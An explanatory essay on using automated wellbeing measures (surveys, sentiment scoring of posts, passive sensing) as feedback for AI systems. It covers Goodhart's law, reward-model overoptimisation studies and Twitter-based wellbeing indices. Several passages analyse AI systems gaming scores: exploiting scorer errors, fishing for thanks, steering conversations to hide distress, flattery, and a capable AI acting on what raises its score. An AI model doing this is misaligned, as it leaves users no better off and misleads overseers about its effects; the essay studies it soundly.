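# Can automated measures of population wellbeing be trusted as feedback for AI systems?

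## What wellbeing measures are and how they become feedback

A wellbeing measure turns something people report, write or do into a number that should track how well their lives are going. Governments already use such measures widely. According to the OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025), close to 90% of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, collected data on life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys by 2023. Ten years earlier, few of them did. Some AI researchers now want to use such measures to judge AI systems, and perhaps to steer them.

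Suppose a company updates its chatbot, which has several hundred million users, making it warmer and more willing to give advice. Over the next month, people use it more and complain about it less. The company wants to know whether those people are better off, but it can't tell from these two figures. Someone may come back every evening because the chatbot helps, or because it has replaced the friends they used to call. The company first has to define "better off". Then it needs a signal relevant to that definition, a way to turn the signal into a score, and a rule about what the score may be used to change.

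### Three kinds of wellbeing

Wellbeing, in the broad sense, is how well a person's life is going for that person. Researchers who measure it by asking people distinguish three kinds. Evaluative wellbeing is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, usually measured by asking how satisfied they are with it on a scale from 0 to 10. Affective wellbeing is how pleasant or unpleasant a person's feelings are over time. The OECD recommends asking about feelings over the past 24 hours or less, because people remember longer periods less accurately, and asking about good and bad feelings separately, because a person can have plenty of both in one day. Eudaimonic wellbeing covers meaning, purpose, autonomy and good functioning.

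The three kinds of wellbeing can move in different directions. In *Changes in psychological well-being across the transition to motherhood*, Tran, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) followed 161 first-time Dutch mothers from the twentieth week of pregnancy to six months after the birth, surveying them in three waves that each included a week of prompts during the day. Between pregnancy and two to three months after the birth, the women's positive feelings and sense of meaning rose while their satisfaction with their lives and relationships fell. Nothing changed significantly after that. Whether motherhood appeared to make them better off therefore depended on which kind of wellbeing was measured. The sample is small, and larger yearly surveys have found that life satisfaction rises around a first birth, so the study is stronger evidence that the measures can diverge than of the direction in which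 any one of them moves.

Even within one kind of measure, a single number can hide differences between groups and between feelings. *How Parents Fare* (Musick, Meier and Flood, 2014) used American time diaries from 2010 and found that parents felt more positive when they were with their children than when they were not. Mothers, though, reported less happiness, more stress and more fatigue in that time than fathers did. The paper also reviews earlier work in which parents reported both more joy and more stress than people without children at home. A measure that subtracts stress from joy could therefore show little difference between the two groups.

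*Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?* (Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues, 2026) compared parents and non-parents among 5,556 people in ten countries. Parents scored slightly higher on meaning, but the two groups barely differed in feelings or life satisfaction. Before adjustment, parents averaged 6.81 on an 11-point happiness scale and non-parents 6.18. Adjusting for sex, age and relationship status cut the gap to 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.97. The study used convenience samples and surveyed each person only once, so it cannot show how having a child affects anyone's wellbeing. A company that compares its heavy users with everyone else has the same problem in judging how its product affects them.

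A chatbot update could easily make the three kinds diverge in the same way. If it persuades people to finish a degree or train for a marathon, their daily mood may fall for months while their sense of purpose rises.

### Which kind should count

Philosophers have long disagreed about what wellbeing consists in, and the answer affects which measure deserves attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

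For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. This favours frequent measures of affect, since satisfaction with life is only one of the many passing states that make up a week. The famous objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. A chatbot that keeps a lonely user content with flattery is like a much weaker version of the machine, and an affective measure would record that contentment like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one thought experiment, so the objection gives reason to worry about affective measures but hardly refutes them.

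Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted this view because choices reveal wants, and technology companies can observe many choices, such as clicks, return visits and renewals. Derek Parfit describes a drug that gives no pleasure, creates a strong craving every morning, and is always free and available. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, addiction to this drug would make you better off. A count of daily visits has the same flaw, because it treats compulsive use as a benefit. One revised version of the theory gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, which brings it close to what a life-satisfaction question measures. This version also has a problem. An orphan raised in a monastery may choose to stay because he has no conception of life outside, and he might well report being satisfied.

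In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023), the philosopher Michael Plant argues further that two implausible results would follow if life satisfaction simply were wellbeing. People could determine how well their lives were going just by judging them, for any reason and at any time. Infants and many animals, who cannot judge their lives as a whole, could not fare well or badly. Plant concludes that life-satisfaction surveys are a useful but non-ideal measure.

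According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond the pleasure or satisfied desire they bring. Eudaimonic questions measure part of this, although feeling that one has friends is not quite the same as having them. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) apply a similarly broad view to AI. They define flourishing as the degree to which all parts of a person's life go well, including the person's community and surroundings. Their questionnaire has twelve items, two for each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They treat the first five as ends and financial security as a means.

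The choice of account can change what a firm decides. A companion chatbot firm that checks mood after a week could reach the opposite decision from one that checks the same users' friendships after two years. VanderWeele and Teubner grant that these chatbots may relieve loneliness for a while, but they think the longer-term effects on flourishing are likely harmful and want developers to discontinue most or all such products. Yet their paper lists longer-term loneliness and how people form relationships among the things that still need study, so their conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. VanderWeele discloses consulting fees from a company called Gloo and a share of the licence revenue that Harvard receives from it, and Teubner co-founded and part-owns another company, Filter Labs.

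The company doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree on a definition of wellbeing, according to the AI researcher Joel Lehman and the coach Amanda Ngo in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*. They argue that people with very different theories agree on many of the ingredients, such as supportive relationships and engaging work, and that societies have always had to manage without a settled definition. Their argument seems right for large harms and gains, but it helps less when the ingredients trade off against each other, as they did for the Dutch mothers.

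### Four families of measure

Four families of measure supply the scores, and "automated" means something different in each.

- Text scoring applies a word list or a language model to public posts or to conversations with a chatbot, so that software does all the work and nobody answers a question.
- Experience sampling prompts people at moments during the day to report how they feel; an app sends the prompts and logs the replies, but the person still supplies the report.
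- Life-satisfaction surveys put the whole-life question to a sample of people, and automation covers the sending, collecting and averaging.
- Passive sensing infers mood or health from phone and wearable data such as movement and sleep, with software doing both the collecting and the inferring.

Software passes on a person's own answer in two of the families and estimates that answer in the other two. The OECD does not allow one member of a household to answer wellbeing questions on behalf of another. A classifier that scores contentment from a chat log also answers on someone else's behalf, with less information about that person than a spouse would have. The score might still be accurate, but this needs to be shown with evidence.

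### Reliability and convergent validity

Two ideas do most of the work in showing it. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. Convergent validity is the degree to which it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Researchers usually express both as a correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. Here are five invented people whose lives stayed much the same for a fortnight:

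| Person | Life satisfaction, week 1 (0–10) | Life satisfaction, week 3 (0–10) | Text score, week 1 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 50 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 70 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 45 |
| E | 8 | 6 | 70 |

The two columns of survey answers correlate at 0.76, which is the survey's reliability over two weeks. The text score correlates with the first survey at 0.33, which is its convergent validity. Noise in both measures lowers this correlation. Even two measures of exactly the same thing can be expected to correlate no more highly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the text score's reliability were 0.60, that ceiling would be √(0.76 × 0.60), or about 0.67. Correcting for noise would then mean dividing 0.33 by 0.67, which gives about 0.5. Because this is still well below 1, the text score and the survey would be measuring partly different things.

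Published reliability figures often show only how well people's answers to the questions on one scale correlate in a single sitting. Cronbach's alpha is a statistic of this kind, and Apostolou and colleagues report values of 0.86 for a five-question life-satisfaction scale and 0.76 for a ten-question scale of meaning. These values do not show whether people would give the same answers next month.

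For a company with hundreds of millions of users, errors that push everyone's answers the same way are much more dangerous than random noise. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, which is why the average in the table stayed at 6 even though all five people changed their answer. Errors in a shared direction don't cancel out however large the sample is, and a correlation doesn't reveal them. Suppose the first survey took place face to face and the second by phone, a switch that the OECD associates with higher answers on average. If the switch added one point to everyone's week-3 score, the reliability would still be 0.76, but the average would rise from 6 to 7 without any improvement in anyone's life.

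Wellbeing measures can't be checked against a known true value, as a thermometer can be in melting ice. Researchers can only compare one proxy, a measurable stand-in for wellbeing, with another, and two proxies can agree because they share a fault. For example, people who answer every questionnaire cheerfully, however they feel, will make two questionnaires agree. Disagreement is ambiguous too, since the text score in the table may be a poor measure of life satisfaction or a decent measure of mood.

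Researchers therefore build the case indirectly, for instance by checking whether people with higher scores go on to have better health. They often do, and the OECD cites a large literature linking life satisfaction, positive feelings and purpose to later health, education and employment. This evidence supports using these questions to describe people, but very little of it comes from settings where a system was adjusting itself to raise the scores.

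### From score to feedback

A measure becomes feedback once somebody acts on it. Some of the people who use the chatbot produce signals, such as messages, survey answers or sleep data from a watch. Software turns these signals into a score, perhaps an average of 6.4. A manager or an algorithm then uses the score to decide whether to keep or withdraw an update, or which style of reply to favour. That decision changes the chatbot, and the same people use the changed version and produce the next round of signals.

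Governments run a similar loop when they adjust policy in response to survey results, but theirs is slower, and they aren't involved while people answer the questions. When wellbeing is scored from conversation text, the chatbot writes half of the conversation. If a new version changes the subject whenever a user sounds miserable, the logs will contain fewer miserable messages, and the score may rise just as it would if users were happier.

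How much this matters depends on what the company does with the score. In monitoring, people watch the score, but nothing changes automatically in response. In a release test, the company uses the score to help choose between versions before or during launch. In training, the company uses the score, or a model's prediction of it, to adjust the system's behaviour directly, often over many thousands of small steps that nobody inspects individually. Optimisation pressure, meaning repeated selection or training for a higher score, increases from monitoring to release tests to training. As it increases, so does the chance of raising the score in some way that doesn't improve anyone's life, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

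The uses overlap. A team that runs a release test every week for two years and always ships the higher-scoring version makes about a hundred selections. This amounts to slow training in which product managers, rather than an algorithm, choose what to keep.

Release tests also differ in what they test. Lehman and Ngo distinguish four levels: what a model can do, how it behaves in set situations, how people use it, and how it affects them. For autonomy, a developer might test whether a model can judge a user's skill level, whether it asks questions before giving answers, which tasks people give it, and whether users feel empowered. Only the last test is about how people's lives are going, and it can't be run until people have used the new version. VanderWeele and Teubner call for both "flourishing benchmarks", which grade the model's replies, and randomised trials, which measure people. A model's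 advice about friendship could score well on a benchmark without improving the life of a user who doesn't act on it.

Lehman and Ngo propose adding feedback based on wellbeing, for example from therapists, to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between replies. Because it takes decades to learn how a life turned out, they suggest short-term proxies such as the quality of a person's close relationships. Yet in the same Gradient essay they warn that measures should not become "direct optimization targets", and a training signal seems to be such a target. Their safeguards are to use many measures instead of one and to revise each as its faults appear. They are particularly concerned about measures that leave out autonomy, because optimising one could produce a paternalistic system that makes people happy by taking decisions for them.

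## How optimising a score separates it from wellbeing

Suppose the chatbot company has built 100 versions of its product. Software scores each version by the average mood it infers from users' messages, and the company will ship the version with the highest score. Each version's score is U = V + E, where V is the average wellbeing of its users and E is error, meaning everything else that affects the score. Picking the highest U favours versions with a high E as well as those with a high V.

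### What picking the best version gains

The simplest case assumes that the score U and wellbeing V are jointly normal with correlation r, so each follows a bell curve and average wellbeing changes linearly with the score. Both are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1 across the versions. Average wellbeing among versions with a score of u is then r × u. Since the company looks only at scores, the winner's expected wellbeing is r times its expected score. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is expected to lie about 2.5 SD above the average, so the winner's expected wellbeing is about 2.5r SD.

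| Correlation r across versions | Winner's expected score (SD) | Winner's expected wellbeing (SD) | Chance that the winner is worse for users than the average version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 2.5 | 1.35 | 6% |
| 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 19% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 69% |

The winning score is equally high in every row. With r at 0.33, the company gets a third of the improvement that the score suggests, which is still worth having. With r at zero, choosing the version with the highest score is no better than choosing one at random. r is negative when whatever raises the score tends to harm users more than it helps them. This would happen if the versions that drew the most cheerful messages also kept people up until two in the morning.

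These SDs describe the spread between versions, which is usually far smaller than the spread between people. If versions differ by an SD of 0.04 points on a 0–10 scale, a gain of 0.83 SD is about 0.03 points. That change is tiny for one person but perhaps not when it affects several hundred million, and it can add up if the company repeats the exercise every week.

Picking the highest scorer from several candidates also inflates its score. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the highest measured score would be expected to be about two standard errors above their true rating. Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but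 that doesn't affect this calculation.

### The correlation that matters

The r in the table is a correlation across versions of an AI system, but validation studies of wellbeing measures usually report a correlation across people or regions. In the previous section's invented example, the text score correlated at 0.33 with life satisfaction across five people. That number can't go directly into the formula, because the company is choosing between versions of the system rather than between people.

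Cheerful people may well write cheerful messages and also be satisfied with their lives, so score and life satisfaction would correlate positively among users of any one version. But versions may differ in score for another reason, such as how often they steer the conversation away from bad news. The correlation could then stay at 0.33 among users of each version but be zero or negative across versions.

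Companies that run many experiments know this problem. In an example from *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024), people who click more may also buy more, yet making headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. The paper uses this as an illustration and builds a simulation on it, so it shows that the relationship can reverse but not how often it does.

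The best measurement of such a gap comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), in which GPT-5 scored four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with a set of reference scores at 0.47 across all replies, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so the judge could do well overall by recognising which prompts tended to get good replies, but this doesn't help it choose among replies to one prompt. Letting the judge choose achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. In the normal model this share equals the correlation r, so the expected share would be 47% based on the overall correlation and 27% based on the within-prompt one. Ties probably explain some of the difference between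 27% and 21%, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and scored both replies the same in two thirds of pairs.

To estimate the correlation across versions, a company needs many past experiments in which it measured both the score and something closer to wellbeing. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for vetting proxies, similarly defines a proxy as reliable if the effects of changes on it correlate with their long-term effects across experiments, if it usually leads to the same decision about what to ship as the long-term effects would, and if both hold in every group of users.

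Chance makes proxies look better than they are in this kind of check. If one version happens to get happier users, its text score and survey answers both go up, so the two measures seem to agree. At Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues compared effects on a short-term and a long-term measure across 96 treatment-control pairs. The slope relating the two was about 50% steeper when they cut each experiment to one million users than when they used 15 million. One remedy is to estimate the two effects on separate random halves of the users, as *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) did with 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies. Provenzano still describes validation as hard, because the benchmark outcome is itself noisy. Few companies are likely to have 262 experiments with a good measure of wellbeing in each.

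### Four variants of Goodhart's law

So far we have assumed that the error stays constant and that the company only chooses among existing versions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes this case from three others in which a measure can fail more badly.

The table shows the regressional case, in which the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. It happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone, and describes this variant as the easiest to beat because a statistician can discount the score in advance. Discounting corrects the estimate of how good the winning version is, but the company still chooses the same version.

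In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system beyond the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between score and wellbeing. A wind gauge, for example, may work well up to its design limit but read too low in a hurricane. Similarly, warmer replies may be associated with higher user wellbeing among the company's existing versions, but that pattern is weak evidence about a version five times warmer than any of them.

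Causal failures occur when someone changes the score by some means other than advancing the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, a teacher changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. In a subtler one, the teacher trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests both rise, but the correlation between them is likely to fall because test-taking skill was partly responsible for it. A chatbot that coaches users to describe their feelings positively could likewise raise a text-based wellbeing score without improving wellbeing, and weaken the score's correlation with other measures.

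The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A product team whose bonuses depend on a wellbeing score is in the same position as the breeders, and so are institutions that coach people before a survey. An AI system could be too, if it were capable enough to tell what raised its score and acted on that knowledge.

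### Rare but very large errors

The table also understates the danger of large errors because it assumes a bell curve, in which errors many standard deviations from the average almost never happen. In a real system, one bug can cause an error large enough to outweigh every genuine difference between versions.

Suppose r is again 0.54 and each version has a 1% chance of a fault that inflates its score enormously, for example by logging blank messages as delighted ones. The fault is unrelated to how good the version is for its users, and its size varies so much that, if several versions are faulty, the one with the largest fault wins. If the company compares 10 versions, the winner's expected gain in wellbeing is about 0.75 SD. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one is faulty, and the expected gain drops to 0.49 SD. With 1,000, a fault is almost certain and the expected gain is close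 to zero, even though the winning score is higher still.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and independent of V, and very high values of V are sufficiently rarer than very high errors. Then, as the company demands an ever higher score, the expected V of the versions that pass falls back to the average V of all versions. If the error is light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the expected V of the versions that pass keeps rising instead.

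Developers often try to limit such damage with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of replies has moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues show that the problem can remain if the score's error is heavy-tailed. A model can then stay very close to the original and earn an extremely high score by producing a rare reply with a huge scoring error, while being no more useful than before. They prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them. When they examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous.

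A 0–10 survey answer is bounded, which prevents the catastrophe in its strict mathematical form. But a bounded score can still contain errors much larger than the usual differences between versions. If versions normally differ by an SD of 0.04 points, a fault that shifts the score by 0.4 points is a ten-SD error, and it fits easily within the scale.

### Goods missing from the score

Optimising a score can also do harm if the score omits some of what people value, even when it measures the rest accurately. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes an AI system that improves some attributes of the world under a limited budget, with an objective that includes only part of what people value. In its example, a system recommends posts. Ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing count equally, and the sum of their squares cannot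 exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score, because these are easier to measure.

Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, so the score is 2 and the true total is 16. As the system optimises, it can reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises the score to 10 and the total to 20. People are better off, and a company that checked at this stage would be pleased. But the score can still rise, and if no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends near 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The score and the total are then both about 14.1, so the score is at its highest while people are worse off than at the start.

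Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the system can trade away whatever remains of it for more of what the score includes. Their proof assumes that the attributes compete for a fixed budget. This fits a user's evening, when time with the chatbot leaves less for other things, but it is too pessimistic where good things support one another, as a better mood and a closer friendship often do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people revise the objective at intervals, much as Lehman and Ngo advise for wellbeing measures.

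### Experiments with reward models

Researchers have measured the rise and fall directly, though for the quality of chatbot replies rather than wellbeing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment. Developers commonly train a chatbot against a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a reply. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters and called its scores gold. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

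They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, many small updates change the model itself. With either method the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R is the gain in gold score, two formulas fit the curves:

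- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Picking the best of 100 replies gives a d of about 1.9. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

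The calculation behind the table can't produce this fall, because with independent, normally distributed error and a positive r, more selection always increases V, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving them higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies and more data made the decline less severe. A penalty on KL divergence only had the same effect as stopping the optimisation early.

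They acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. For a wellbeing score, this may be the largest gap.

The same pattern appears in newer methods. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a language model grading each answer against a written list of criteria. A stronger model from another developer served as the gold judge. In the main medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell more steeply, dropping 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. When Yang and colleagues randomly left out about half of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them, the drop shrank to 16.4 points.

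More comparison data also increases the achievable gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons used to build the proxy from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%. They also conclude that the KL budget, which limits how far training may move the model, should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human raters.

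Stopping early isn't always safe either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty proxies in a small model that can be solved exactly. Optimising the first, which overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. The second overrates a bad output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. A wellbeing score that overrates flattery could have this second kind of error, since chatbots already flatter users and training on user ratings can make them do it more.

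Several other remedies reduce the problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that averaging over several reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it. Another remedy is to keep updating the reward model as the system changes, so that its errors don't stay the same. Some methods, such as the one in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), use a small number of trusted labels to decide how strongly to optimise. The researchers who located a peak could all do so because they had a gold score. A company optimising wellbeing has none, and the nearest substitute is a held-out measure, which it keeps out of training and selection and uses only to check the result.

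### Five routes to a higher score

For wellbeing scores in particular, there are five routes by which the number can go up while wellbeing does not.

1. Exploiting scoring error. The system brings about signals that the software misreads as wellbeing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that some AI judges reward answers made up only of punctuation. If a mood classifier treats "thank you" as a sign of contentment, a chatbot that fishes for thanks will score well.

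2. Changing what people express. The software interprets the messages correctly, but people now say something different about the same feelings. A user who gets a helpline number every time they complain may stop complaining. The chatbot that changes the subject when someone sounds miserable works in the same way.

3. Changing who is measured. This is a composition effect: the average moves although no individual has changed. Suppose 80 users would answer 7 and 20 would answer 3, for an average of 6.2. If half of the unhappy users give up on the product, the average among those who remain is about 6.6.

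4. Changing the standard people rate by. Researchers call this response shift. A chatbot that keeps reminding a user how much worse others have it may turn a 6 into a 7 while the user's life and daily feelings stay as they were. A new standard can also do real good, for instance when someone stops envying a richer neighbour and feels better for it, so a shift in the answers is not enough to show that the gain is false.

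5. Sacrificing what is unmeasured. Here the score may be entirely right about what it covers. The user does feel better this week, but the cost falls on other people, such as a partner who now spends the evenings alone, or on later times, when the user has lost touch with friends. It may also fall on other goods, such as the ability to make a hard decision without asking the chatbot first.

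## Sentiment analysis of public posts

Scoring public posts is a cheap way to estimate a population's wellbeing because it doesn't require a survey. Most of the research uses Twitter, now called X, which for years let academics collect posts in bulk. With such data, the chatbot company could score each city's posts every week and look for a change after its update. Whether a change would mean anything depends on how the posts are scored.

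### From posts to a regional average

Researchers collect posts, work out where each one came from, decide how much each author should count, score the text, and average the scores for each place.

Analyses that need to know where posts come from must discard nearly all of them, because only about 1–2% of tweets carry location data, according to *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (Iacus, Jain and colleagues, 2025). Some of these tweets include exact coordinates, while others only name a place, and the researchers then use its centre. People who share their location may write differently from people who don't, and a bigger sample of located tweets wouldn't correct for any such difference.

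Early studies averaged all posts together, which gives accounts that post often a lot of influence. Suppose 99 residents post 30 times each and a shop posts 3,000 cheerful adverts. The shop's posts then make up about half of the average. If researchers average each account's posts first and then average the accounts, the shop's share drops to 1%. *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) describes one comparison in which averaging by person raised the typical correlation between Twitter language and 27 health outcomes from 0.59 to 0.63.

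Researchers can also reweight users to match the census. If people under 40 make up 60% of a county's Twitter users but 40% of its residents, each younger user gets a weight of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and each older user gets 1.5. If the younger users' average score is 6 and the older users' is 5, the county's score falls from 5.6 to 5.4. Twitter doesn't supply reliable ages or incomes, so researchers usually have to infer them from the same tweets, and reweighting still leaves out people who never post.

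### Scoring the text

The oldest method uses a list of words. LabMT, for example, covers about 10,000 common English words and gives each a valence, which is the average happiness that raters assigned to it on a scale from 1 to 9. A place's score is the average valence of the listed words that people there use, weighted by frequency:

score = Σ(f × v) / Σf

Here f is the number of times a word appears and v is its valence. These are invented figures for five words in two counties:

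| Word | Valence | Uses in county A | Uses in county B |
|---|---|---|---|
| lol | 7 | 50 | 10 |
| love | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| great | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| tired | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| taxes | 3 | 10 | 30 |

County A scores 600/100, or 6.0, and county B scores 540/100, or 5.4. Without "lol", the scores are 5.0 and 5.2, so a single frequent word determined which county looked happier. LIWC, another popular tool, is even simpler. It reports the share of all words that belong to a category such as positive emotion, counting every word in the category equally.

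Supervised models learn their weights from examples, which can be sentences that people have labelled as positive or negative, the posts of individuals who also reported their life satisfaction, or the posts of whole counties with known survey averages. A model trained on counties will use any pattern in the language that predicts the survey answers, whether or not the words are emotional. To test it, researchers train it on nine tenths of the counties, use it to predict the survey averages of the rest, and repeat this until they have a prediction for every county.

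Language models can also use context to distinguish "I'm feeling down" from "I'm down for it". To build the Human Flourishing Geographic Index, Iacus and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and ran it on 2.6 billion American tweets from 2013 to 2023. For each of 46 aspects of flourishing, the model rates a tweet low (−1), medium (0.5) or high (1), or gives no rating if the tweet doesn't express that aspect. A county's score for an aspect is the average of these ratings. If ten tweets express happiness, with five rated high, two medium and three low, the score is (5 + 1 − 3)/10, or 0.3.

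Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on unseen tweets from 0.29 to between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on how much of the data went into training. Twelve human coders determined the correct answers by checking labels that other language models had proposed. The accuracy figures measure how well the model identifies what a tweet expresses, which may not reflect how its author's life is going. One training example, a complaint about not being able to sleep for the rest of the week, is labelled "low" for happiness, life satisfaction, hope and belonging to society, although a tired person with a good life could easily have written it.

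### Comparing the scores with Gallup surveys

The most informative comparison of these methods comes from Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*. They scored 1.53 billion English tweets from 2009 to 2015 and compared the results with 1.73 million phone interviews by the polling company Gallup. The comparison covered 1,208 US counties in which Gallup had reached at least 300 people. These are some of the correlations that Jaidka and colleagues found between the text scores and the survey averages:

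| Scoring method | Life satisfaction | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive emotion | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| LIWC positive emotion without three words | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| LabMT | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| LabMT without 15 words | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Model trained on labelled sentences (Swiss Chocolate, positive emotion) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model trained on individuals' life satisfaction | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Model trained on county survey results | 0.62 | 0.51 |

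Counties whose posts contained more "positive" words were, on average, less satisfied with life. They also had worse health and higher mortality, so an oddity in Gallup's questions can't fully explain the result. Estimates from the models that learned from data all correlated with the survey results in the expected direction. The models trained on the county surveys did best, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.64 across life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness. They had an advantage because they were trained on the same measures they had to predict, although always in other counties.

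Much of the trouble came from three words, "lol", "love" and "good", which together made up about a quarter of the positive words LIWC counted. People write "lol" to flirt, to be ironic, to show sympathy or to soften a sentence, so it is weak evidence that anyone is happy. The correlation turned negative, instead of just noisier, because people used these three words more in poorer counties, and the misleading positive words as a group were especially common in the South and Southeast. Some words on the negative list, such as "frustrating" and "embarrassing", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more.

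Removing the three words changed the sign of the correlation with happiness, but only made the correlation with life satisfaction less negative. Editing a list this way also requires a survey to show which words are misleading, so a company without one would have no reason to suspect "love".

A model trained on the surveys avoids the problem by learning what the words indicate in practice. It can treat "taxes" and "mortgages" as good signs, since people who mention them tend to be better off. But much of what it detects is therefore prosperity. Counties' life satisfaction correlated at 0.59 with a simple index of income and education, and the best text model only reached 0.62. In their supplementary information, Jaidka and colleagues report that Twitter language significantly improved on the index for happiness, worry and sadness, but they do not list life satisfaction. Kjell and colleagues'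 comparison is more favourable to text. Twitter language correlated at 0.54 with life satisfaction in a government health survey, and income alone at 0.35.

A score that rests largely on signs of prosperity, such as talk of mortgages, could rank counties well and still hardly change when people start to feel better or worse. This is a serious problem for judging a chatbot update, because an update won't change who has a mortgage.

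### Individuals, regions and health

Posts are a much weaker guide to the wellbeing of individuals than of regions. Jaidka and colleagues also studied 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the same questions as Gallup's respondents. The LIWC positive list correlated with their wellbeing at just 0.04, and the trained models correlated at less than 0.25. Other studies have found somewhat higher correlations. *The value of social media language for the assessment of wellbeing* (Sametoglu, Pelt and colleagues, 2024) pooled 32 correlations from 18 studies. The average was 0.33 for individuals (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40) and 0.54 for regions (0.37 to 0.67).

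Regional figures are higher partly because averaging over thousands of people removes much of the noise in individual posts, and probably also because incomes differ between places. The two averages match the two positive correlations in the earlier table of winning chatbot versions, but they can't replace those correlations because they compare people or places rather than versions.

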